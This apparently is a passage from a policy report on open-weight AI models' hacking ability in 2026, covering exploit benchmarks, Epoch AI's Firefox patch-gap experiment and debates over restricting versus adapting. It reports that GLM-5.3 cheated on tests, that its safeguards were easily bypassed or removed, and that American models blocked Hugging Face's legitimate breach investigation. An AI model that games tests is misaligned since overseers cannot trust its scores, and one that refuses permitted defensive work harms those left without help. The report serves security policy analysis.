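The Kimi K3 score comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), and the scores Z.ai published come from Baptista and Chen. The testers did not all use the same set-up, so the small difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview means little. The rise from 21.4% to 54.4% in two months is probably too large to be explained by differences in set-up.

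Anthropic had meanwhile moved on to Mythos 5, which was still well ahead of GLM-5.3 at building exploits. In a timed test that Z.ai ran, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. Mythos 5 also gained more from the four extra hours, completing 66 more tasks compared with 25 for GLM-5.3.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). These percentages are much lower than those in the table because Anthropic counted only complete exploits. In a second test, with 100 tasks based on open source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero, which Anthropic took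 as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

In another trial, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several previously unknown weaknesses and produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3's safeguards were much weaker than those of the hosted Claude models. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with safeguards. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether costs about $1,200. Anyone who expects to use the model often would soon save enough time to justify the expense.

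Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments think a downloadable rival is dangerous. But CAISI, which has no such interest, had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete multi-stage attacks but sometimes broke the rules of a test to get the right answer. Scores may therefore exaggerate its ability where testers don't check for cheating, but a working exploit against a real browser is harder to dismiss.

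### The Firefox experiment

Epoch AI tested how useful GLM-5.3 would be to an attacker watching for software updates. Open source developers often publish the code for a fix before users receive it. During this interval, known as the patch gap, an attacker can learn about a weakness that most users' computers still have.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. A person who visited a prepared web page would have had files stolen without clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. No provider's safeguards stopped the researchers, although they had described the work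 as a security exercise.

The $1,000 excludes most of what the researchers spent. Including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, the Firefox research cost more than $100,000, or at least $16,700 for each version. That total is a better guide to what a first attacker would need, although someone with more experience might spend less. But much of the money went on preparation that did not have to be repeated for each version. If an attacker shared the finished set-up, others would have to pay only the $1,000.

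The same approach failed against Google Chrome, despite about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The quality of a program's defences still made a difference, since the same model had very different results against two browsers at a similar cost.

Firefox is also safer than it was during the experiment. The attacks on its latest versions needed a second, unpublished weakness, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

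The patch gap complicates the case for Project Glasswing and similar programmes. Each weakness defenders find leads to a repair, and the published repair may show attackers where to look. Finding more weaknesses makes software safer in the long run, but it puts more pressure on developers to deliver each repair quickly.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5

By November attackers could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a better model than GLM-5.3. Moonshot AI had filtered security material out of part of the model's training data and put it on its hosted service in October, before publishing the weights. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared it with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. No open-weight model had reached this level before.

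Kimi succeeded three times on the easiest range and Mythos 5 twice. Kimi also completed the attack once on a harder version of the same network, where Mythos 5 came close but did not finish, according to Martin. Both failed on the hardest range, so the evidence that they are equal comes mainly from two versions of one small network.

A successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, the ten attempts on the easiest range would have cost $420, or $140 for each of the three successes. At those prices, a criminal could afford to try many networks. But few valuable real networks are as exposed as these undefended ones, and AISI cautions that success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

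### Measuring the open-weight lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Epoch AI compared models on an index that combines several hacking tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI reported that the lag had "broadly held".

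The table gives these estimates, together with the lags that CAISI's and Anthropic's comparisons imply.

| Source | Open-weight model | Closed model or models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AISI, short tasks** | GLM-5.2, June | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February | 4 months |
| **AISI, short tasks** | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| **AISI, The Last Ones** | GLM-5.2, June | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
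| **CAISI, combined tests** | GLM-5.2, June | Claude Opus 4.6, February | 4 months |
| **Anthropic, exploit tests** | GLM-5.3, August | Mythos Preview, April (nearly matched) | 4 to 5 months |
| **Epoch AI, combined index** | GLM-5.3, August | Best closed models at the time | 6 to 7 months |
| **AISI, new ranges** | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | Mythos 5, June | About 5 months |

The estimates differ partly because the tests measure different things. AISI's short tasks each test a particular skill, such as analysing a program without its source code. A model has five attempts at each of 70 tasks. On a range, it has to plan and carry out a long attack, and one difficult step can stop it. GLM-5.2 compared less well with closed models on the ranges than on the short tasks, but AISI cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to stay focused through a long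 task. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them.

The lag also depends on the dates used to measure it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare the best open-weight model of late October with closed models from six to seven months earlier, in March or April, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August instead would shorten the lag by about two months, bringing it close to most of the other estimates.

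Scores also depend on how testers run each model. AISI did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it expects its results to understate their ability slightly. CAISI turned off the closed models' external safeguards because refusals would have lowered their scores. This is the right way to compare ability, but an ordinary criminal has to use closed models with their safeguards on, so their practical advantage over open-weight models is smaller for that person than the scores suggest.

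All these estimates start from the date a developer released or announced a closed model. The developer usually has the capability for some time before that, so the lag behind its best internal model is longer.

It is too early to be confident that the lag has narrowed since 2025, because the two ranges overlap and AISI's July estimate relied on just two open-weight models. The lag in one field is also a poor guide to the lag in another. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability at four months in 2026, while its *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

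Even if the lag stays constant, attackers can download better models every few months. These models may also cost less to use. In AISI's tests, one long run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was less capable on these ranges.

### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

The first reported harms were modest. In August the security company Dream found that attackers had used open source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. In mid-September, *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) reported clear evidence that criminals used AI to write fraudulent emails, copy websites and carry out parts of attacks, but no sign of an increase in attacks through previously unknown weaknesses. Criminals could still earn enough from weaknesses that were years old, so they had little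 reason to look for new ones.

People in the industry began to call October "Black October" because so many critical weaknesses became public that month, including some in GitLab, a service that programmers use to manage code. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of the month, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly eight times as many reports a day.

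On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not new types of attack. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

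These reports show that attacks increased and that AI contributed, but they are much weaker evidence about the role of open weights. The rise that the NCSC describes began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which suggests a link. However, the NCSC said that while some attackers used cheap open models, others bought illicitly resold access to models, which does not require published weights. The hacker who attacked at least 14 companies with Claude and GPT-5.2 did not need an open-weight model either.

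The Japanese count includes breaches whether or not they involved AI. Many probably did, but others may have been ordinary password thefts or attacks on machines without the latest updates. A single breach at a company that stores data for others could also lead to many reports. The FBI's warning was about AI-enabled attacks in general.

The kind of attack is better evidence of what caused the increase than the timing. The NCSC judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. If so, attackers were mostly exploiting known weaknesses and poor maintenance, and AI let them do more of this with less effort. Older open-weight models could already help with much of this work. The ability to build sophisticated new exploits, which led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, does not seem to have caused most of the increase.

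Investigators may miss some uses of open-weight models in attacks, though, because no provider has records of a model run on an attacker's own computer, and the victim often sees only the break-in.

### Lambert's forecast

The increase in attacks tested a public forecast by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. Lambert expected such a model to lead to more security incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than suddenly changing the risk.

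At the end of October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being nervous about it. "Fine" now seemed to Lambert the wrong word, because the software industry would have to change how it worked, at considerable expense. Lambert also gave more credit to people who had predicted a new era of instability, but still rejected podcast host Rob Wiblin's claim that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the wrong hands.

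Lambert argues that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone with Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit the prepared web page and then use the stolen files. Lambert also notes that specialists who respond to attacks were under strain, which could mean that more people and money were going into repairs. The disruption had so far mainly affected organisations that run large digital services. One possible exception was the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which paused withdrawals in late October after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert considers the cryptocurrency industry a poor indicator because it has a long history of thefts.

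Lambert's description of an acceleration fits the evidence better than either "fine" or "disaster". The NCSC also found more of the same kinds of attack. But if AI caused even half of an eightfold increase in reported breaches, that would be a large harm within a few months. The forecast had also barely been tested. When Lambert wrote the reassessment, attackers had been able to use GLM-5.3 for about two months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public.

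### What the delay bought

Defenders had a little under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic's restriction accounts for at most part of that time, because Z.ai would have needed months to develop a similar model even if Anthropic had opened Mythos Preview to every customer. In the meantime, the restriction kept attackers from using the model through stolen accounts or by getting past its safeguards. It may also have slowed competitors somewhat, since Anthropic saw no attempts to distil the model.

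The main result was the discovery of 10,000 weaknesses, and its value depends on how much of the affected software the owners repaired and updated before August. The EternalBlue attacks showed that some organisations take months to install even an urgent repair. Five months is long enough for careful organisations to install repairs for weaknesses the partners found in April, but not necessarily for those found in July. By the same standard, Z.ai's two-week delay was too short for most users, although it let the company's partners test the model and start on the most urgent repairs.

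The head start left important software exposed. In September and October, GLM-5.3 could still compromise every new version of Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Chrome withstood the same model, but this doesn't show how much of the difference was due to early access to better AI.

The time was also less useful to defenders outside the selected group. Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, had to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models. The safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2, according to Axios. GLM-5.2 is a weaker, downloadable model, but it was more useful to Hugging Face because it didn't block the requests.

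Closed models are still ahead because they have continued to improve. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, completed the range that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, one will match Astra between March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach the current level of the best closed models in 2027.

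## Preventing misuse, delaying it or adapting to it

If open-weight models keep matching closed ones within about half a year, AI companies cannot permanently keep a hacking ability from criminals. People who accept this still disagree about whether preventing misuse is feasible, often because they have different outcomes in mind.

### Three meanings of "feasible"

A policy against misuse could aim for any of the following:

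- **No misuse:** nobody ever uses the capability to cause serious harm.
- **Later misuse:** attackers get the capability months or years after they otherwise would.
- **Less harm from misuse:** attackers have the capability, but they succeed less often or do less damage.

If a new model let criminals carry out 100 attacks a year, each costing its victims $1 million, a government that wanted no misuse would have to stop all of them every year. Delaying the model's spread by six months would prevent about 50 attacks and save victims $50 million, but the attacks would then begin at the same rate. Better backups that cut the cost of each attack to $200,000 would save $80 million a year without stopping any attacks. Both measures could be well worth paying for, even though neither would prevent all misuse.

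The argument that prevention eventually fails is about the strictest of these aims, which a single holder can defeat by removing the safeguards. Uren applies the same standard in calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren was responding to a warning about AI-assisted attacks that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued in June 2026. Uren wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Five months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to confirming this forecast, although it needs a server full of expensive chips.

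The same column describes another fight that nobody expects to win. Operation Endgame, an international police operation, shuts down the networks that criminals use to distribute malicious software. Its latest action took down 106 servers and domains, and Dutch police cleaned nearly 15,000 infected websites. Some services it had closed earlier came back within three to six months, but the criminals had to spend time and effort rebuilding, and they trusted one another less afterwards. Uren compares this work to mowing a lawn, which is worth doing even though the grass grows back.

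Delaying the spread of AI models may be worthwhile for the same reason. However, nobody can withdraw a model's weights after publication, whereas the police can close a criminal service again when it returns.

### Restricting the spread

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a detailed case for keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a dual-use technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and that governments should restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. If it favours attackers but the harm stays local, they consider it debatable whether to restrict it.

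They would restrict AI that can help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. A pathogen can spread faster than scientists can develop a cure, and infrastructure operators may leave known weaknesses unrepaired for years.

Their proposals cover chips, weights and hosted models. Governments would license sales of advanced chips and track where each one went. Software in the chip could estimate its location from the time signals take to reach known landmarks, and disable the chip if it was in the wrong country. Developers would protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, and countries would agree to ban the release of open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist. Providers would verify customers who wanted access to dual-use capabilities, and would be presumed partly liable if someone used their models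 to cause serious harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not try to keep weights from the most powerful states. They think this would take years and force American companies to dismiss many of their researchers, since Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most of these companies. They expect rival governments to cooperate against terrorists out of self-interest, as the United States and Russia did to secure nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Brookings Institution's *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by participants from both countries, discusses whether the United States and China could do the same for AI.

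The weakest part of the proposal is its comparison between advanced chips and enriched uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. This is good evidence that larger training runs produce better models, but not that a particular ability will continue to require a lot of computing power.

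Toner bases an objection on this point in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A policy can target the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at the time, or a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Frontier models need enormous data centres, so governments can find their developers. A fixed capability needs less computing power each year, so controls on it have to cover more and more people. Misuse depends on fixed capabilities, because a terrorist needs a model that is good enough for the attack, not the most advanced one.

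Toner illustrates the difficulty by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Supporters of restriction can reply that defenders will have frontier models to protect against attackers using weaker models. Toner accepts that this will work in some cases, but sees it as one way to prepare for attacks rather than a reason to aim for nonproliferation.

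Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to Toner's position than Toner suggests. They call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and value it partly for giving governments time to make society more resilient, though Toner reads them as wanting to stop the spread of dangerous capabilities indefinitely. Toner also supports some delay, but they disagree about how much a delay is worth. Toner favours modest steps, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, and doubts that tracking AI chips can prevent terrorist misuse. Toner has also found that many other advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two.

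### Using the delay to prepare

Toner instead proposes treating the time before a capability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For hacking, Toner suggests helping infrastructure operators improve their security, building the best available AI into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, the suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks earlier, and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these as illustrations, not as expert recommendations.

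Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open-weight models, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. If open-weight models are six months behind closed ones and a reliable forecast comes four months before the first closed model has the capability, defenders have ten months to prepare. Forecasting does not restrict anyone's access to AI, but people have to trust a forecast enough to spend money acting on it.

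Toner admits that the approach could fail if several new threats arrive at once or the necessary changes take too long. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which might leave no buffer at all.

A buffer is also of little use if governments act slowly. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens. Toner's list of measures included DNA screening, but the new American rules on it do not take full effect until October 2027.

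In September 2026, just after scientists had shown that AI could help produce new viruses, *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argued that there was still time to prepare for biological threats. It called for layered defences before the ability to make AI-enabled weapons became undeniable. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues organise their proposals for the United States similarly, with separate plans for preventing an attack, detecting it, tracing who was responsible, responding and recovering.

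### Adapting after a capability spreads

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some dangerous capabilities will spread. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability without changing the capability or who has it. Adaptation has a similar meaning in climate policy, where it refers to preparing for the warming that happens despite efforts to cut emissions.

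They trace harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, other people gain access to it, one of them uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Training, access controls and providers' safeguards act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the other three, and Bernardi and colleagues illustrate it with fraudulent emails that criminals write with AI to break into a company:

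- **Avoidance** makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and the state can punish offenders.
- **Defence** makes the use less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to recognise fraudulent emails and limit who can open sensitive files.
- **Remedy** reduces the damage after a success. The company can keep false documents among the real ones so that a thief cannot tell which to trust.

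These measures can work well together even if each is mediocre. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the damage from each success, total damage falls to an eighth. This assumes that each measure works equally well regardless of the others, but avoidance may deter mainly the weakest attackers and leave the more capable ones.

Governments and companies also have to keep revising their defences as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of identifying and assessing the risks, finding and comparing possible responses, then putting the best ones into practice and measuring the results. They call society's capacity to carry out this cycle "resilience".

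The cycle can fail at any step. People may not agree that a risk is real, the responsible agency may lack money or staff, or countries may fail to coordinate. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AI leaves much less time to act. Compensation can replace stolen money, but some harms, such as deaths, are impossible to remedy.

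Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as an addition to controls on AI, not a replacement for them. They recommend that developers release new models in stages to give everyone else more time to adapt.

### Resilience or restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more critical of restriction. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. They propose resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

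In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call a policy "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burdens people who did not cause it, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. An emergency order forbidding a company to publish a model would do all three. They argue that such a policy needs a stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive policy could deal with the same risk.

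They also consider nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If someone discovered a much cheaper way to train models, the controls could fail, and a society that had relied on them would be unprepared. Governments might respond with ever stricter measures, such as licences for new models or limits on where AI researchers can travel. Better hospital security, by contrast, helps whether the attacker has a stolen model, an open-weight model or no AI.

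Kapoor and Narayanan do not reject every restriction. They consider American chip export controls a modest measure that reasonable people can disagree about, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

Their essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI justifies extraordinary measures because it acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee. This unpredictability is some reason for caution before release, because a specific defence against an unknown danger is hard to prepare. But it also makes rules against such capabilities hard to write, whereas backups, spare hospital beds and emergency plans help in many kinds of disaster.

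Kapoor and Narayanan themselves raise a more serious difficulty with their position. Resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they think the US government is bad at all of this. Restricting a few companies is easier. Even if nonproliferation is unrealistic because governments cannot enforce it for long, resilience may be unrealistic too, because they will not pay for it. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments will need to improve at ordinary policymaking anyway, since AI will not be the last dual-use technology. This is a good reason to try, but the improvement may not come in time.

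The line between resilience and restriction is not always clear. Kapoor and Narayanan count DNA screening as resilience, while Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a model for restricting access to AI. Both sides support it because it targets a step an attacker needs and interferes little with other people.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and announce a nonprofit that will study ways to improve it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so the case for resilience does not depend on believing that AI is weak or about to slow down.

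### The case for open weights

Supporters of open-weight models often argue that a developer should weigh the benefits of publishing a model's weights against the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds. If an attacker has a 20% chance of success with existing tools and a 21% chance with the new model, the marginal risk is one percentage point rather than the full 21%.

The argument is sound for a single release, but small increases can add up, as Bengio and colleagues caution. If an attacker starts with a 20% chance of success and each of 20 successive models multiplies that chance by 1.05, it grows to about 53% (20% × 1.05²⁰). Measuring each model against a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in a particular year, would reveal the total increase, but it would also count earlier developers' contributions against the latest one.

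The starting point also depends on what other developers will do. If a competitor is certain to publish an equally capable model next month, publishing today adds only one month of risk. But the competitor may reason the same way, and both could then publish because each expects the other to, even if both would prefer that neither did.

Marginal risk is therefore a stronger defence for the tenth open-weight model with a capability than for the first.

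The other main argument for open weights is that defenders need them, as Hugging Face did when the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help with a breach. Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers as a historical precedent. These programs feed huge numbers of unusual inputs into other software to see whether it fails, and they have long found weaknesses on a scale that no person could match. Anyone can download them, including attackers, but they became a standard defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

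The precedent is encouraging but limited. A fuzzer can show that a program fails, but an attacker usually must do more work to turn the failure into an exploit, and GLM-5.3 can do some of that work. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that earlier changes in hacking were painful. When malicious software first spread across the internet, attackers briefly had a large advantage, and 15-year-olds could knock leading websites offline. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at particular risk from AI. An open-weight model is free to download, but these organisations may have nobody who can run it or fix the flaws it finds.

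The defenders' argument is weaker in biology. Researchers can use an open-weight model to develop vaccines and treatments, but they cannot distribute a fix for the human immune system over the internet.

### What six months is enough for

A delay fully protects defenders who can prepare before it ends. For those who need longer, it shortens the period of exposure by the length of the delay. With a delay of six months, a company that needs two months to prepare is ready in time, and a hospital that needs 14 months is exposed for eight months instead of 14.

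But if a better model appears every four months and the hospital always needs 14 months to prepare, it will still be exposed to one model when the next becomes downloadable. It will never catch up unless it learns to prepare faster. The company that needs two months will be ready for each model before it becomes downloadable, if it learns about each new capability at the start of the delay. Defenders outside a programme such as Project Glasswing may learn about new capabilities later and have less time to prepare.

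A browser passes this test easily. A browser maker that releases weekly updates can issue 26 in six months, and most users receive each one automatically. If the maker has early access to a strong model, it can find and fix many old weaknesses before attackers get a similar model. The delay helps less against weaknesses that programmers introduce later, or against attackers who study newly published fixes, as Epoch AI showed with Firefox.

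A delay would not give companies enough time to repair or replace most industrial equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a power or water company may be unable to install a software fix because its systems must keep running, because the software's developer has gone out of business, or because other machines depend on the old version. A company that replaces its control equipment gradually over 15 years replaces about 3% of it in six months and about 7% in a year, so no plausible delay gives it time to replace everything.

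In six months, the company can still disconnect equipment that does not need the internet, limit who can log in remotely, and practise running the system by hand. Hospitals can check their backup generators. Spare parts are harder to get in that time, because some large power-grid transformers can take years to replace.

Scientists can't start designing a vaccine against a new pathogen until they know which pathogen they face. They published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the United Kingdom authorised the first fully tested vaccine nearly 11 months later, in December. Even if the release of an AI model were delayed by 11 months, scientists could not have a similar vaccine ready for an AI-assisted attack, because they would not know in advance which pathogen the attacker would choose.

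Governments can still use the delay for preparations that work against many pathogens. Six months may be enough to stockpile masks or expand wastewater testing for signs of an outbreak. It is not enough to develop a universal flu vaccine, which researchers have been trying to do for decades. Factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine take years to build but would speed up the response to any later outbreak.

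A six-month delay in misuse helps most the people who can already act quickly. Those who need the most protection tend to be slower, so starting early and reducing the damage from an attack matter more for them.

### When one success is a catastrophe

How much partial prevention helps also depends on how the harm grows with the number of successful attacks. If half as many criminals succeed at fraud, and each steals the same amount, the victims lose half as much. But if a single success could start a pandemic that killed millions of people, the chance that anyone succeeds matters most.

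In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most technologies so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would have failed because other scientists would have made the same discovery, and governments could not have removed every piece of glass and metal.

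According to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop every small group from acting in secret, and the world has no reliable way to solve problems that require all countries to cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would cause mass destruction even if it badly harmed them. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

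Bostrom then compares two technologies that each take five semi-skilled people a year of work to use. One produces a small nuclear bomb, and the other a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. The bomb would be a terrible danger, but most cities would probably survive. The biological agent would probably destroy civilisation within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

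A short calculation shows the effect of reducing the number of attackers in each case. If *N* attackers each have an independent probability *p* of success, the expected number of successes is *Np*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *p* at 1%, halving the number of attackers has these effects:

| Attackers | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 500, reduced to 250 | 5, reduced to 2.5 | 99.3%, reduced to 91.9% |
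| 100, reduced to 50 | 1, reduced to 0.5 | 63.4%, reduced to 39.5% |
| 10, reduced to 5 | 0.1, reduced to 0.05 | 9.6%, reduced to 4.9% |

If each successful attack adds to the harm, halving the number of attackers halves the expected harm. If a single success would be catastrophic, the benefit depends on how many attackers there are to begin with and how likely each is to succeed. Stopping half of 500 attackers changes little, because one of the rest will almost certainly succeed, but stopping half of ten nearly halves the risk. Partial prevention lowers the risk in every row, but it helps most when attackers are already few or unlikely to succeed.

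Restriction and adaptation can strengthen each other. If each of 50 attackers independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 39.5%. Restrictions that keep the capability from half of them would lower it to 22.2%. Defences that stop three-quarters of otherwise successful attacks would instead reduce each attacker's chance of success to 0.25%, and the overall chance to 11.8%. With both measures, the overall chance would be 6.1%.

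Few people would accept a 6.1% chance of a pandemic that kills millions, even though it is far lower than 39.5%. If that were the chance every year, the chance of at least one such pandemic over ten years would be about 47%. With equally good defences, keeping the ten-year risk below 1% would require that there be only about four attackers in the whole decade.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and real attackers are not independent. If one group publishes a method that works, everyone else's chance of success rises. But a failed attempt may alert the police and lead to better defences. Nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack, and an open-weight model might change that number as well as their chance of success.

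Some forms of misuse, such as hacking, don't fit neatly into one case. Most hacking does harm that adds up, but a single attack, NotPetya, spread around the world and caused billions of dollars of damage. Still, computer owners can usually restore their systems, so even a very large attack is often easier to recover from than a pandemic.

Bostrom argues that full protection against every black ball of this kind would require extremely effective policing and constant surveillance of everyone, everywhere. Such a system could do enormous harm under a bad government. Toner similarly objects that indefinite nonproliferation could require ever more intrusive controls and still fail. Bostrom also suggests narrower measures for biology, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA so that customers do not need their own machines. These measures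 would not eliminate the risk, but they would put far fewer people under surveillance.
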